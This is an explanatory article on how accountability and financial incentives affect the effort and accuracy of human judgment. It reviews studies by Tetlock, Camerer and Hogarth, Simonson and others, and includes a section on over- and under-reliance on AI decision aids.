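# Accountability and financial incentives as drivers of effortful judgment

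## What are accountability, performance pay and effortful judgment?

Organisations try to get people to think harder before they judge by using accountability and financial incentives. A bank may require a loan officer to explain each decision to a supervisor, or it may pay her a bonus for every loan the borrower repays. Both practices are based on the assumption that people often judge less carefully than they could, and that they will take more care when the result has consequences for them.

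*An accountability account* (Hall, Frink and Buckley, 2015) traces scholarly interest in accountability to research on negotiation in the early 1970s. *The Effects of Financial Incentives in Experiments* (Camerer and Hogarth, 1999) describes a disagreement between economists and psychologists. Economists presume that people in experiments work harder and better for more money, while psychologists believe that interest in the task usually produces steady effort without pay, and doubt that extra effort always helps. After reviewing 74 experiments that varied payment, Camerer and Hogarth rejected the extreme positions that incentives make no difference and that they always remove errors of judgment.

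### Cognitive effort

Cognitive effort is the attention and deliberate reasoning that a person spends on a judgment. Researchers word the definition differently. Fleming, Robinson and Roiser (2023), in *Measuring cognitive effort without difficulty*, describe it as the ability to vary how deeply one engages with a task. *The Role of Cognitive Effort in Emotion Regulation* adds that people typically find such effort unpleasant, and distinguishes a task's demands from how demanding it feels, since the two can differ widely. Accountability or pay is needed to motivate effort because it is unpleasant. Some people do enjoy mental work, however, and Camerer and Hogarth note that they volunteer for experiments in disproportionate numbers.

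Nobody can observe effort directly, so researchers infer it from indirect measures, each of which can mislead. The simplest is response time. A person who takes forty seconds over a question instead of ten may have reasoned for longer, or may have spent the extra time worrying about being wrong. People also slow down when two options are hard to tell apart. In *Rethinking fast and slow based on a critique of reaction-time reverse inference*, Krajbich, Bartling and colleagues (2015) found that no type of choice was systematically faster in two sets of choice data once they accounted for how strongly people preferred one option to the other. *Cognitive Reflection, Decision Biases, and Response Times* recommends particular caution about the exact length of long response times.

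Information search is measured by the number of facts or documents a person looks up, which shows what she opened but not whether she used it. Another measure is the complexity of her stated reasons, such as how many considerations she mentions and whether she answers objections. Its drawback, especially in studies of accountability, is that someone who expects an audience has a motive to write impressive reasons whether or not she thought harder. *Structuring Accountability Systems in Organizations* (Tetlock and Mellers, 2011) therefore separates the effect of accountability on what people say they think from its effect on how they think.

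Bodily measures are harder to fake. In a 1969 experiment described by Camerer and Hogarth, Kahneman and Peavler had people learn eight digit-noun pairs, then offered them either one cent or five cents for recalling the noun paired with a given digit. Pupils widened on average from 3.99 to 4.04 millimetres when five cents was announced, and from 3.97 to 3.98 when one cent was announced. Recall was 55% under the higher payment and 18% under the lower. The difference in pupil size was tiny, though statistically reliable. Pupils also widen with excitement, so pupil size still has some of the ambiguity of response time as a measure of effort.

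Asking people how hard they worked creates another source of confusion. *Dissociations between data-driven and goal-driven effort reports* distinguishes the effort a task required from the effort a person chose to invest, and an answer to a loosely worded question may refer to either.

Some researchers instead offer people a choice between an easy task for little money and a demanding one for more, and take refusing the demanding task as a sign that people want to avoid effort. Fleming and colleagues object that people also fail demanding tasks more often, so they may refuse because their chance of winning the reward is low. To address this, they use a task in which people sort nine digits into odd and even, and only the order of the digits changes. Switching often between odd and even takes more effort, although the operations stay the same. Each person's time limit is based on their own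 earlier speed.

*Is it cognitive effort you measure?* (Mækelæ, Klevjer and colleagues, 2023) compared three behavioural measures of cognitive effort across six studies with 663 participants. The measures were how far people avoided a demanding task, how much money they gave up to avoid one, and how well they did on reasoning problems that have an obvious but wrong answer. The correlations between the measures were all below 0.1, so they were almost unrelated. This result concerns differences between people, whereas most experiments on accountability or pay compare groups on a single measure, so it does not invalidate those experiments. It does mean that the choice of measure matters, because a finding about response time need not hold for information search.

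### Accountability

Accountability is a person's expectation that they may have to justify their judgments to someone, with consequences for doing so well or badly. Tetlock and Mellers break it down into who must answer to whom, for what, under which ground rules, and with what consequences for passing or failing. People may have to answer for how they reached a decision (process accountability) or for its result (outcome accountability).

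People respond to the accountability they believe they are under, which Hall and colleagues call felt accountability. It requires that a person believe she might be evaluated, even if she never is, that she might have to explain herself, and that rewards or sanctions depend on the evaluation. The audience must also matter to her. A rule that a supervisor reviews every loan decision therefore creates little felt accountability in an officer who is sure that nobody reads the files. Responsibility is a related idea that includes a person's own values and strongly held beliefs, while many researchers use the word accountability only when there is an outside audience.

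In ordinary speech, "accountability" covers several conditions that can occur separately. Someone may observe a loan officer's decisions without knowing who made them. Her name may be on the file, which makes her identifiable, even though nobody grades the work. A supervisor may grade it without ever asking for an explanation. Or she may have to give reasons for her decisions, perhaps anonymously.

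*Accountability as a Deterrent to Self-Enhancement* (Sedikides, Herbst and colleagues, 2002) shows why the separation matters. American students wrote a short essay on space exploration and then graded it themselves. In the first experiment, with 77 students, those who expected to defend their grades to an accomplished graduate student gave themselves 6.31 on average on a nine-point scale, against 6.82 for those whose grades were confidential. In the second, all 82 participants were told that the same named person would see their essay and grades. Students who were anonymous to that reader gave themselves 9.43 on average on an eleven-point scale, against 7.71 for those who had to defend their grades in conversation. Having a reader evidently did not restrain students' grades as much as having to defend them.

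A third experiment, with 150 students, separated the effects of identifiability and reason-giving. Identifiable students who had to justify their grades averaged 7.21. Students who had to justify them in writing, but anonymously, averaged 7.94, not significantly different from the 8.27 averaged by students who had nothing to justify. Sedikides and colleagues concluded that identifiability lowered the grades, and in a fourth experiment they traced its effect to the expectation of being evaluated and a greater focus on one's own weaknesses.

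The conclusion needs some caution. When the experimenters checked, 40 of 45 students in the identifiable group believed that they would have to justify their grades, but only 28 of 49 in the anonymous group did, so the groups differed in whether they expected to give reasons as well as in whether they could be identified. Sedikides and colleagues adjusted for this belief statistically, and the differences between the groups remained. A lower grade is also not necessarily more accurate, because the experimenters compared the groups' grades with each other and not with an outside mark. The identifiable students may have been more modest about their work because they thought harder, or simply because they did not want to look conceited.

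When people do think in anticipation of an audience, they may engage in pre-emptive self-criticism or defensive bolstering. Pre-emptive self-criticism means thinking through the audience's possible objections before committing to a view. Defensive bolstering means gathering reasons for a position already taken, so as to look justified. Both take effort, but only self-criticism gives people much chance of changing their minds.

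### Performance pay

Performance pay depends on the accuracy or quantity of what a person produces. Suppose a firm asks someone for twenty forecasts. A flat fee, which is not performance pay, gives her $20 however many are correct. A piece rate gives her $1 for each correct forecast. In a variant, each correct forecast earns only a chance of payment. Under a target, or quota, she receives $20 if at least fifteen forecasts are correct and nothing otherwise. In a tournament, the most accurate of ten forecasters receives the whole prize.

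These schemes reward an extra correct answer differently. A piece rate pays as much for the twentieth correct forecast as for the first. A forecaster with a target of fifteen gains nothing from further effort once she reaches it, and one who is far behind in a tournament has little reason to keep trying. However, a 1996 review by Bonner, Young and Hastie, as summarised by Camerer and Hogarth, found little systematic difference in results between the types. Experimenters also mix the schemes, which makes them difficult to compare cleanly.

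### From lever to effort to accuracy

For accountability or performance pay to improve judgment, it must raise effort, and the added effort must raise accuracy. Bonner and Sprinkle (2002) group the conditions that affect these two steps under four headings: the person, the task, the environment and the incentive scheme.

Accountability or pay may fail to raise effort because the person is already trying as hard as she cares to. Paying volunteers who enjoy puzzles, for example, adds little effort. Payment can also displace unpaid motives such as interest or duty, which is known as crowding out. Total motivation then rises by less than the payment would suggest, or even falls.

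Effort may also rise without improving accuracy. In a 1992 experiment that Camerer and Hogarth report, Libby and Lipe showed people 28 checks that an accountant might look for when auditing a firm. Some participants received a flat $2. Others earned ten cents for each item they remembered, with a $5 bonus for each of the top five people. The incentive made people work about three minutes longer. It raised the number of items they recalled unaided from 9.8 to 12.0, but the number they recognised in a longer list rose only from 15.8 to 16.3. Effort helps people search their memory, but does much less to help them recognise something they have seen before.

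Effort and performance should not be treated as interchangeable, because trying harder may not improve results when a task is too easy or too hard. In 1968, Kahneman, Peavler and Onuska asked people to repeat four-digit strings, adding 0 or 1 to each digit. Higher pay widened their pupils, a sign of effort, but did not improve their answers because they were already right 88% of the time at low pay. Samuelson and Bazerman studied a bidding problem whose best answer very few people can work out, and real money did not improve the bids. *Affective Influences on the Intensity of Mental Effort*, an overview of 25 years of laboratory work, reports that most of its studies found the predicted changes in bodily signs of effort without matching changes in performance. This is unsurprising, since many of the tasks were easy.

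When a task is neither too easy nor too hard, the effect of payment depends largely on skill, which Camerer and Hogarth call "cognitive capital". They cite an experiment by Awasthi and Pratt in which paying about $2.42 for each correct judgment raised the average time on the task from 4.2 to 5.7 minutes but reduced the share of people making errors only from 46% to 41%. Among participants who scored high on a test of perceptual skill, the share fell from 44% to 21%. Such skill usually takes days or years to build, so a bonus announced at the start of an hour-long session comes too late to create it.

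A small calculation brings the two links together. Suppose that a quick guess is right 60% of the time, and that careful thought raises this to 80% at a cost, in time and strain, equivalent to 1 unit of money. Let V be what a correct answer is worth to the person over and above a wrong one. Guessing yields 0.6V on average and thinking yields 0.8V − 1, so thinking pays only if

0.2V > 1, that is, V > 5.

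With a prize of 4 units, guessing yields 2.4 and thinking yields 2.2, so a person who guesses is not making a mistake. With a prize of 10 units, guessing yields 6 and thinking yields 7, so thinking is the better choice.

Suppose the person lacks the skill for the task, so that thought raises her accuracy only from 60% to 61%. The condition becomes 0.01V > 1, and the prize must exceed 100 units. In general, V must exceed the cost of thinking divided by the gain in accuracy. Training that raised her accuracy with thought from 61% to 80% would therefore increase her willingness to think as much as a twentyfold increase in the prize. Camerer and Hogarth report similar evidence from one kind of auction, in which Smith and Walker estimated that a single session of experience moved bids towards the theoretical prediction about as much as a tenfold increase in pay.

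Accountability fits the same calculation, since V can include a supervisor's respect or avoiding an embarrassing meeting. But an audience may reward an answer that is easy to defend more than one that is right, and people then put their effort into making their answer defensible. The calculation also treats the 80% as fixed, but people sometimes perform below their skill under very high stakes or close scrutiny, which psychologists call choking under pressure. In that case, a larger prize lowers the accuracy it was meant to raise. People also don't usually know their own percentages, so someone who overestimates how much thinking will help may work hard without benefit.

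### AI decision aids

An AI decision aid gives a recommendation, prediction or answer to a person who makes the final decision. The loan officer might see a computed risk of default beside each application, which she can accept or reject. Rejecting it is called an override. Over-reliance means accepting the system's advice when her own judgment would have been better, and under-reliance is the opposite error. Automation bias means using a system's output in place of one's own search and checking.

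An aid changes the calculation because accepting its answer takes almost no effort. Without an aid, the alternative to thinking was a guess with 60% accuracy. If the aid is right 75% of the time, thinking that reaches 80% accuracy adds only 5 points, so the prize must exceed 20 units, instead of 5, to justify the effort. If the aid is right 85% of the time, a person who thinks without it does worse than one who accepts its answer, whatever the prize. Effort is then worthwhile only for checking the aid. If checking takes 1 unit of effort and raises accuracy from 85% to 87%, the prize must exceed 50 units. Effort can add less as the aid improves, even though the aid's remaining errors may be serious.

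More motivation can also push people towards under-reliance. Camerer and Hogarth describe a 1986 experiment in which Arkes, Dawes and Christensen asked people to predict from grades which of 20 students had won honours. The experimenters gave participants a simple formula, told them it was right 70% of the time, and warned them that it was hard to beat. People with no incentive mostly used the formula and got 66% right, while those who earned ten cents a trial tended to abandon it and got 63% right. The experimenters did not measure effort directly, but Camerer and Hogarth read the result as extra effort that made the predictions worse.

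## When does expecting to explain a judgment make people think harder?

People who expect to explain a judgment have more reason to think hard when they don't know their audience's views, because they can't simply agree with them. A loan officer who knows that her supervisor distrusts restaurants can refuse a restaurant owner's application and expect no trouble. If she doesn't know what he thinks, she has to be ready to explain why she believed the owner's sales forecast or why she turned away a sound business.

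Philip Tetlock, a psychologist then at the University of California, Berkeley, based his account of accountability on this difference. In *Social and Cognitive Strategies for Coping With Accountability*, Tetlock, Skitka and Boettger (1989) assume that people usually make up their minds in the quickest way that works. If people know what the audience thinks, the quickest way is to agree. If they don't know and have not yet taken a position, they prepare for objections from several sides (pre-emptive self-criticism). Once they have committed themselves, they mostly defend their position (defensive bolstering).

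On this account, people think harder when they don't know their audience's views because they can no longer take the easier route of winning its approval by agreeing with it. Its approval need not matter more to them than any other audience's.

### Reasoning for known and unknown audiences

Tetlock measured the complexity of people's reasoning with a score called integrative complexity, which trained coders assign to a text on a scale from 1 to 7. A text scores 1 if the writer sees only one side of an issue, for example by saying only that capital punishment is barbaric. It scores 3 if the writer recognises more than one consideration, such as the horror of some crimes and the risk of executing an innocent person. It scores 5 if the writer also connects the considerations, perhaps by supporting execution only for especially vicious crimes where guilt is beyond doubt. Coders judge the structure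 of the reasoning and ignore the position, so supporters and opponents of a policy can score equally well, and a high score does not mean that the reasoning is correct.

In a 1983 experiment, Tetlock had people report their political views, and some of them expected to justify those views to another person. According to Psych Safety's *Accountability*, a summary of a later chapter by Tetlock, people who knew whether the listener was liberal or conservative shifted their stated positions towards the listener's and reasoned in no more complex ways. People who did not know the listener's politics kept their positions, and their reasoning became more complex.

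Kunka (1985), in *Sociopolitical Orientation and Self-Presentation in the Measurement of Moral Judgement*, reports that the opinions of people facing the unknown listener did shift slightly in the liberal direction. Tetlock suggested that they were making a best guess about the listener, whom the experimenters had described as a university student. People usually know something about a real audience. If Tetlock's account is right, the more easily they can guess what it thinks, the less reason they have to prepare for several sides.

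In the 1989 experiment, 325 participants wrote down their thoughts on four issues: affirmative action quotas, tuition fees at the University of California, a freeze on nuclear weapons, and the death penalty. The experimenters promised one group complete anonymity. The rest expected to justify their opinions to another participant in a taped conversation. Some of them knew nothing about that participant's views, some expected a consistent liberal, and others a consistent conservative.

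Among people who listed their thoughts before stating a position, average complexity was 1.56 with no audience, 1.66 with a liberal audience, 1.76 with a conservative one and 2.05 with one whose views were unknown. The last score was significantly higher than each of the others. The increase was statistically significant on three of the four issues, and the difference on the fourth, tuition fees, was in the same direction. When people listed their thoughts only after stating a position, accountability lowered complexity.

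The gap between the unknown audience and no audience was about 0.9 standard deviations, based on a rough calculation from the published test statistic. That is large by the usual conventions of psychology, but the absolute change was modest. An average of 2.05 is about halfway between seeing one side and recognising two, so the unknown audience seems mainly to have led more people to mention a second consideration. Few participants can have worked out how the considerations were related.

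The averages give little support to an alternative explanation that Tetlock and colleagues considered, which is that people facing an unknown audience avoid disagreement by moving to the middle of the scale. On a seven-point scale with a midpoint of 4, the anonymous group averaged 4.80 and the group facing an unknown audience averaged 4.68.

The researchers also calculated what share of each person's thoughts fell on the side, liberal or conservative, that the person mentioned more often. It was 82% with no audience and with a liberal audience, 75% with an unknown audience and 74% with a conservative one. The participants were mostly liberal, so a conservative listener was likely to disagree with them. Expecting a conservative audience therefore made people's thoughts about as mixed as expecting an unknown one did, even though it raised complexity much less.

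### Hearing about the audience before or after the evidence

People may have held opinions on the death penalty for years. Tetlock also gave people new evidence to judge, which let him vary whether they learned of the audience before or after reading it.

One of these experiments, from 1983, used a murder trial. A juror who reads the prosecution's evidence first may form an impression of guilt and read the defence's evidence in that light, so she might reach a different verdict if she read the same file in the opposite order. Psychologists call the extra influence of early evidence a primacy effect. Tetlock and Boettger (1989), in *Accountability*, report that accountability eliminated the primacy effect in this experiment and improved people's memory of the evidence. According to Psych Safety, the benefit appeared only when people knew they were accountable before they saw the evidence.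 In some other mock trials, the latest evidence carries the most weight, and the experiment doesn't show whether accountability corrects that effect too.

Tetlock and Kim (1987), in *Accountability and Judgment Processes in a Personality Prediction Task*, used the same timing manipulation with a task that had right answers. Participants saw how real people had answered 16 items of a personality questionnaire and predicted how the same people had answered another 16. One group knew from the start that they would have to justify their responses, a second found out after reading the first 16 answers, and a third responded anonymously.

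The people who knew from the start formed more complex impressions and made more accurate predictions than either of the other groups. Their confidence also matched their accuracy more closely. Someone who is 80% sure of each prediction, for example, should be right about 80% of the time, but people are often overconfident. Tetlock and Boettger report that the increase in complexity statistically accounted for the more accurate predictions and the better-matched confidence, as one would expect if the extra thinking caused the improvement. Their analysis cannot prove that it did, because the experimenters did not control complexity directly.

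The result also helps distinguish the effect of accountability from that of high stakes in general. Tetlock and colleagues point out that making a judgment task more important has increased overconfidence, whereas accountability reduced it. A person who cares more about being right may become more attached to her answer, while having to face questions about it gives her a reason to look for its weak points.

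At least two things could explain why a late announcement does not help. People who read the evidence casually remember only parts of it, and they cannot go back and notice what they missed. They have also formed an impression by then, and learning that they must justify it may lead them to defend it. The loan officer is therefore more likely to benefit from hearing about a review before she opens the file than when she has almost decided.

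In a 1985 experiment, Tetlock studied how people infer a writer's views from an essay. Readers tend to conclude that a writer believes what he wrote, even when they know someone else chose his position. Accountability reduced this tendency, known as over-attribution, and made readers more sensitive to the pressures on the writer.

It is less clear than in the personality task whether the readers' judgments improved. *Reconsidering the 'bias' in 'the correspondence bias'* questions the common view that such inferences are errors. An assigned essay might still contain some evidence about its author, in which case a reader who ignored it completely would also be making a mistake. The essay experiment is better evidence that accountability changes judgments than that it makes them more accurate.

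### Thinking differently or only talking differently

In their 1999 review, Lerner and Tetlock asked whether accountability changes how people think or only what they say they think. It is especially hard to tell from complexity scores, because people can add the typical marks of complex rhetoric to a paragraph without reconsidering anything. In an interview with Beck (2017), Tetlock gave "however", "although" and "but" as examples of these marks.

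The 1989 experiment on policy issues partly addresses this doubt. The experimenters told accountable participants that their written thoughts were confidential, and only later said that the conversation partner would see their ratings of each policy. Participants therefore had little reason to embellish their thoughts. But they knew a conversation was coming, and some may have used the list to rehearse for it.

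The timing experiments offer stronger evidence. In the personality task, participants who learned of the audience before reading the questionnaire answers did better than those who learned of it afterwards. Both groups expected to justify their predictions by the time they made them, so both had the same motive to sound careful. Accountability must therefore have affected more than what people said, and the difference must have arisen while they were reading the answers or forming their impressions.

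Improved accuracy is better evidence of harder thinking than improved calibration, because a person may look better calibrated just by lowering her stated confidence, which would not make her predictions more accurate. The better memory for evidence in the murder case is also hard to explain as a change in how people present themselves.

Tetlock and Boettger tested the same question differently. They asked 160 undergraduates to make predictions about other people, including the grade average of a student who studied either 3 or 31 hours a week. Some participants also read irrelevant details, such as the student playing tennis or racquetball three or four times a month. Such details usually make people's predictions less extreme, which psychologists call the dilution effect. Other participants read additional relevant facts, such as the hard-working student finding his courses extremely interesting.

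Accountable participants were swayed more by the irrelevant details than unaccountable participants were, and they also responded more strongly to the additional relevant facts. Fear of sounding extreme cannot explain the stronger response to relevant facts, because it would have made predictions more moderate whatever participants had read. Accountable people appear to have used more of the information they were given, but they did not get better at judging which of it was useful.

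This finding supports the view that accountability changes thinking, and it also shows why more thinking can lead to worse judgments. In the murder trial, considering everything helped keep people from settling on a verdict too early. Only one or two facts mattered in the grade prediction, so people who tried to take account of everything gave the tennis too much weight.

When people know what their audience wants to hear, they may say it without believing it. But the experiments suggest that people do at least some additional thinking when they learn early that they will have to explain a judgment to an audience whose views they don't know.

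### The audience that helps most

Lerner and Tetlock concluded from the literature that people are most likely to think effortfully and self-critically when they learn, before forming an opinion, that they will be accountable to an audience whose views they don't know. The audience should also care about accuracy and about how people reach their judgments, be reasonably well informed, and have a legitimate reason to ask about those judgments.

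Tetlock's experiments bear most directly on when people learn that they will have to explain a judgment and whether they know their audience's views. Early notice affects how people read the evidence and whether they commit to a judgment too soon. People who don't know their audience's views can't simply agree with them. Each condition matters less without the other, since someone who learns in advance what her supervisor wants has more time to supply it.

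When their audience cares about accuracy, people have a reason to focus on the question itself and not on their delivery. If the audience is interested in how a loan officer reached her judgment, she benefits from reasoning well even when luck partly determines whether the borrower repays.

The audience's knowledge determines which objections people need to anticipate. Tetlock and Boettger describe accountable people as preparing for the objections "that a well-informed audience might raise". A loan officer can leave an applicant's short-term debts out of her reasoning if her reviewer has never seen a balance sheet and would not know to ask about them.

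Some evidence for this condition comes from experiments in which people expected to pass on their impressions to someone who knew nothing about the subject. Tetlock and colleagues note that this expectation increased over-attribution, while accountability reduced it. People who must explain something to a novice may simplify it. The comparison is imperfect because the two situations differ both in what the listener knows and in whether people have to justify their views.

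People are more likely to accept a demand for reasons when they consider it legitimate. An officer may resent a review if she thinks it exists to catch her out or that the reviewer has no business reading her files. She is still formally accountable, but she has little wish to satisfy the reviewer and may give the shortest answer that will pass.

Workplaces seldom meet all the conditions. Employees learn their managers' opinions within weeks, and many reviews begin only after something has gone wrong, long after the decision. Rotating reviewers, or drawing them from another department, would make their views harder to predict. Managers can also easily tell staff about the review before they open a case. These suggestions follow from laboratory results, but the experiments lasted a single session and involved strangers. In an office, a reviewer's views may not stay unknown for long.

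### Support and failures outside the original experiments

Researchers outside Tetlock's group have also found benefits from accountability. Tetlock and Mellers cite a 1983 study by Kruglanski and Freund in which accountable people took evidence against their hypotheses more seriously. They also cite work by Hagafors and Brehmer, and by Murphy, in which accountability helped people judge more accurately how things vary together. These studies used different tasks and measures from Tetlock's, so the whole effect is less likely to depend on his way of scoring texts.

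The rise in complexity has not always appeared. In an undergraduate thesis, *The Effect of Accountability on Dialectical and Elaborative Complexity*, Ploger (2018) asked 185 students for their views on abortion, immigration, climate change and gun ownership. Some answered anonymously, while others expected to explain their views to a person whose opinions they did not know. The two groups' answers did not differ significantly in complexity (p = 0.324). An experiment of this size should have detected a difference as large as the one found in 1989 fairly easily, so a small sample is not a convincing explanation.

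Another possible explanation for the failure is that students in 2018 already held firm positions on abortion and guns, since people with a position to defend do not become more self-critical when held accountable. Significantly more people also dropped out of the accountable group, so those who remained may have differed from the anonymous students from the start. In the 1989 experiment, accountable participants felt more nervous than anonymous ones (4.30 against 3.11 on a seven-point scale), but they also enjoyed themselves more (3.93 against 3.15). Ploger's result suggests that some people would rather leave than explain themselves on a divisive subject. An organisation that makes an unpleasant review optional could therefore lose the people whose judgment it hoped to improve.

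*The social context of accountability*, another thesis, tested the idea in performance appraisal, where prior opinions should matter less. It had 191 women rate an interviewer's work. Some expected feedback on how they justified their ratings, and some expected a reward for ratings that matched the true performance scores. Raters who did not know their supervisor's opinion therefore had several of the favourable conditions: unknown views, an interest in reasons, and an interest in accuracy. Accountability still did not produce the predicted rise in complexity or accuracy.

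Neither thesis repeated the 1989 procedure exactly, and a student thesis is weaker evidence than a large, preregistered replication. Together, the two theses suggest that the listed conditions make careful thinking more likely but don't guarantee it. The list also doesn't show how much improvement to expect when every condition holds.

Accuracy is even harder to improve. Ruscio (2000) had 112 people make clinical predictions, a task on which experts are overconfident and do worse than statistical formulas. Accountability improved the quality of participants' confidence under some conditions but was unrelated to their accuracy. A person who expects questions may notice how uncertain she is, which is useful if it leads her to seek more evidence or a second opinion. But she can notice her uncertainty without knowing which facts in the patient's file predict the outcome.

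## When does accountability produce conformity or self-justification?

Expecting to explain a judgment can also make it worse. People may agree with an audience whose views they know, or spend their effort defending a position they have already taken. They may also make mistakes because they think harder.

### Agreeing with a known audience

Tetlock calls the shortcut of agreeing with a known audience the acceptability heuristic. In their 1989 experiment on policy issues, Tetlock and colleagues measured how far people moved towards their audience. On a seven-point scale where higher scores meant more liberal opinions, anonymous participants averaged 4.80. Those who expected to justify their opinions to a liberal averaged 5.49, and those who expected a conservative averaged 4.37. The shift towards the conservative may have been smaller because the participants leaned liberal and were less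 inclined to move to the right.

These averages come from people who wrote down their thoughts before rating the policies. Other participants also knew about their audience in advance but rated the policies first, and their ratings hardly shifted, averaging 4.71 with a liberal audience and 4.67 with a conservative one, against 4.64 when anonymous. If agreeing were an effortless reflex, both groups should have shifted about equally. Tetlock and colleagues concluded that people had shifted by thinking about how the other person saw the issue and adopting part of that view.

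The lists of thoughts fit this explanation. People expecting a liberal listed an average of 2.00 liberal and 0.49 conservative thoughts per issue, compared with 1.75 and 0.78 among anonymous participants. Adjusting for these differences reduced the shift in opinions but did not eliminate it, so some people probably also changed the opinions they reported without changing what they believed.

People who know their audience's views still think about a judgment, but they mostly don't look for objections to those views. A loan officer whose supervisor distrusts restaurants might spend an hour on a restaurant's application, listing reasons why restaurants fail.

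In his interview with Beck, Tetlock said that people sometimes shift their views towards an audience's deliberately and sometimes without noticing. He called these changes "elastic-band shifts" when people return to their old view once the audience has gone. The 1989 experiment did not measure opinions again later, so it can't show how many of the shifts were of this kind.

Agreeing with one audience can also make it harder to deal with another. Negotiators who must justify a deal to the people they represent find it harder to compromise, according to research by Pruitt that Tetlock and colleagues cite. The most plausible reason is that their constituents favour toughness, so they refuse concessions to look strong.

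A person who must answer to two audiences that want different things cannot satisfy both by agreeing with them. *Coping with accountability cross-pressures* (Green et al., 2000) describes two kinds of response. Some people look for a complex compromise, which takes a lot of thought. Others avoid the decision by passing it to someone else, delaying it or leaving the situation. Giving a loan officer a second reviewer with opposite views might therefore make her think harder about an application, or it might make her put off the decision.

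### Defending a position already taken

Once a person has stated a view, agreeing with her audience is much less appealing, because changing her view may suggest that she lacks conviction. She is then more likely to turn to defensive bolstering.

In the 1989 experiment, anonymous participants who rated the policies before listing their thoughts averaged 1.64 for the complexity of their reasoning. Accountable participants who did the tasks in the same order averaged 1.47 with a conservative audience, 1.39 with an unknown one and 1.32 with a liberal one. The unknown audience is the most informative case because accountability to it had raised complexity among people who had not yet stated an opinion.

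People became more one-sided only when they had taken a position and also expected to defend it. Tetlock and colleagues had expected a private commitment to simplify thought too, but the complexity of anonymous participants' reasoning was about the same after rating the policies as before. The participants who became more one-sided may have noticed inconsistencies in their own views and wanted to remove them, or they may have been collecting arguments for the conversation. The experiment cannot separate these explanations, and both could be true.

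Some evidence suggests that the same worry about criticism lies behind both self-criticism and defensiveness. Socially anxious participants reasoned in more complex ways than others when they faced an unknown audience and had not committed themselves to a position, but in simpler and more one-sided ways when they had to defend a stated position to a conservative. Both results need repeating because they were among many exploratory tests of personality, most of which found nothing.

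Self-justification becomes expensive when people keep spending money on a decision that has gone badly, which psychologists call escalation of commitment. Tetlock and colleagues describe a 1979 experiment by Fox and Staw in which decision-makers chose how much more to invest in a failing policy. Participants were most likely to increase the investment when their jobs were insecure and they answered to a sceptical board of directors. Accountable participants also found it harder to admit a mistake and to write off sunk costs, which are money already spent that can't be recovered.

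A sceptical board gave the person who had chosen the policy a reason to continue it, because stopping would have confirmed the board's doubts about them, while continuing left some chance of proving the board wrong.

A made-up loan shows how these motives can conflict with the interests of the organisation. A restaurant owes a bank $50,000 and asks for another $20,000. If the loan officer refuses, the restaurant closes and the bank recovers $10,000. If she agrees, there is a 30% chance that the restaurant survives and repays the full $70,000, and a 70% chance that it closes anyway and the bank recovers $10,000. Ignoring interest, the bank can expect

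0.3 × $70,000 + 0.7 × $10,000 − $20,000 = $8,000.

The bank would do better to refuse and take the $10,000. But for the officer, refusing means explaining a failed loan now, while lending gives her a 30% chance of never having to explain one. She may also exaggerate the restaurant's chances as she gathers reasons for her original decision. If she comes to believe they are 50%, the second loan seems worth $20,000 to the bank, and she can recommend it with a clear conscience.

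Tetlock suggested to Beck that people may regard self-justification as a more perverse response to accountability than conformity is. An officer who conforms at least considers someone else's view, while one who defends herself puts her effort into resisting other views.

### Giving weight to irrelevant facts

Thinking more doesn't help if people think about the wrong facts. Tetlock and Boettger found that when people predicted a student's grades, irrelevant details swayed those who were accountable more than those who weren't.

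Unaccountable participants who knew only how many hours a student studied predicted a grade average 0.58 points above or below the university's average of 3.0. When they also read irrelevant details, the difference fell to 0.32 points. Among accountable participants, it fell from 0.62 to 0.11. The irrelevant details reduced the influence of study time by about 45% in the unaccountable group and about 82% in the accountable group.

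The same participants also judged, on an 11-point scale, how likely it was that a psychotherapy patient was a child abuser. Details such as an IQ of 110 or a skiing injury moved their judgments closer to the midpoint. The average distance from it fell from 2.35 to 1.45 points without accountability, and from 2.55 to 0.45 with it. Each average comes from only 20 people, but the pattern was the same in both tasks.

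Participants' written comments suggest how this happened. One participant read that the student had never dated anyone for more than two months, inferred that he was emotionally unstable, and expected poor grades. Another took his cheerfulness as a sign of superficiality. A third reasoned that because he played sport occasionally, he must have plenty of energy for his studies. In a preliminary test, at least 80% of judges had rated each of these details as worthless for predicting grades. The experimenters had also told participants that they might not find the information useful.

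Among people who read irrelevant details about the student, those who were accountable scored 2.10 for complexity of thinking, compared with 1.50 for those who were not. When Tetlock and Boettger adjusted for complexity, the extra dilution under accountability weakened in both tasks but remained statistically significant for the grade predictions. More complex thinking probably explains some, but not all, of the extra dilution.

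Tetlock and Boettger acknowledge that participants may have been reasonable to use the irrelevant information. People seldom mention irrelevant facts in ordinary conversation, so a participant could fairly assume that the experimenters had mentioned tennis for a reason. A participant who expected the experimenters to interview her had even more cause to use everything they gave her. A later experiment supports this objection. *The conversational basis for the dilution effect* (2005) reports that irrelevant information no longer diluted people's judgments when the experimenters gave them reason to doubt that the usual rules of conversation applied.

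This explanation makes the participants look less foolish, but the practical problem remains. A loan file contains many facts that nobody selected for their relevance, such as the applicant's hobbies or the colour of the shopfront. An officer who assumes, as people do in conversation, that every detail is relevant will find meaning in them. This presumably has a limit. Tetlock and Boettger expect dilution to disappear when nobody could connect a detail, such as methane storms on Jupiter, with a student's grades.

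Accountability also doesn't always increase dilution. According to *The impact of accountability on the processing of nondiagnostic evidence* (2006), earlier studies found that irrelevant evidence diluted auditors' judgments too, but that accountability did not change the size of the effect. Auditors already expect others to review their work, so being told they are accountable in an experiment may add little to the accountability they feel. Their training may also have taught them which facts to ignore. Either way, the increase in dilution found among students may not carry over to experienced professionals.

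### Choosing the option that is easiest to defend

Many choices, such as whether better quality is worth a higher price, have no correct answer that a person can work out. Shafir, Simonson and Tversky (1993) propose in *Reason-based choice* that people often make such choices by looking for reasons that justify an option to themselves and others. But a reason can be easy to state without being a good guide to the choice.

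Simonson's *Choice Based on Reasons* (1989) tested whether people rely more on such reasons when they expect to justify their choices. The 372 students chose between products, such as a $1.90 six-pack of beer with a quality rating of 65 and a $2.80 six-pack rated 75. Some students also saw a third six-pack that cost $3.10 and was rated 75, so there was no reason to choose it over the $2.80 one. For others, the third six-pack cost $2.20 and was rated 65, which made it a worse choice than the $1.90 one.

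Adding a clearly inferior third beer should not affect the choice between the first two. In practice, an inferior option tends to draw people towards the option that clearly beats it. Researchers call this the attraction effect or decoy effect. When students believed their answers were confidential, 67% chose the $2.80 beer if the third beer was clearly worse than it, and 57% chose it if the third beer was clearly worse than its cheaper rival. Among students who expected their classmates to evaluate their choices, and perhaps ask for reasons, the shares were 87% and 53%. Averaged over the beers and a similar choice between cars, the effect was about 17 percentage points larger when students expected to justify themselves.

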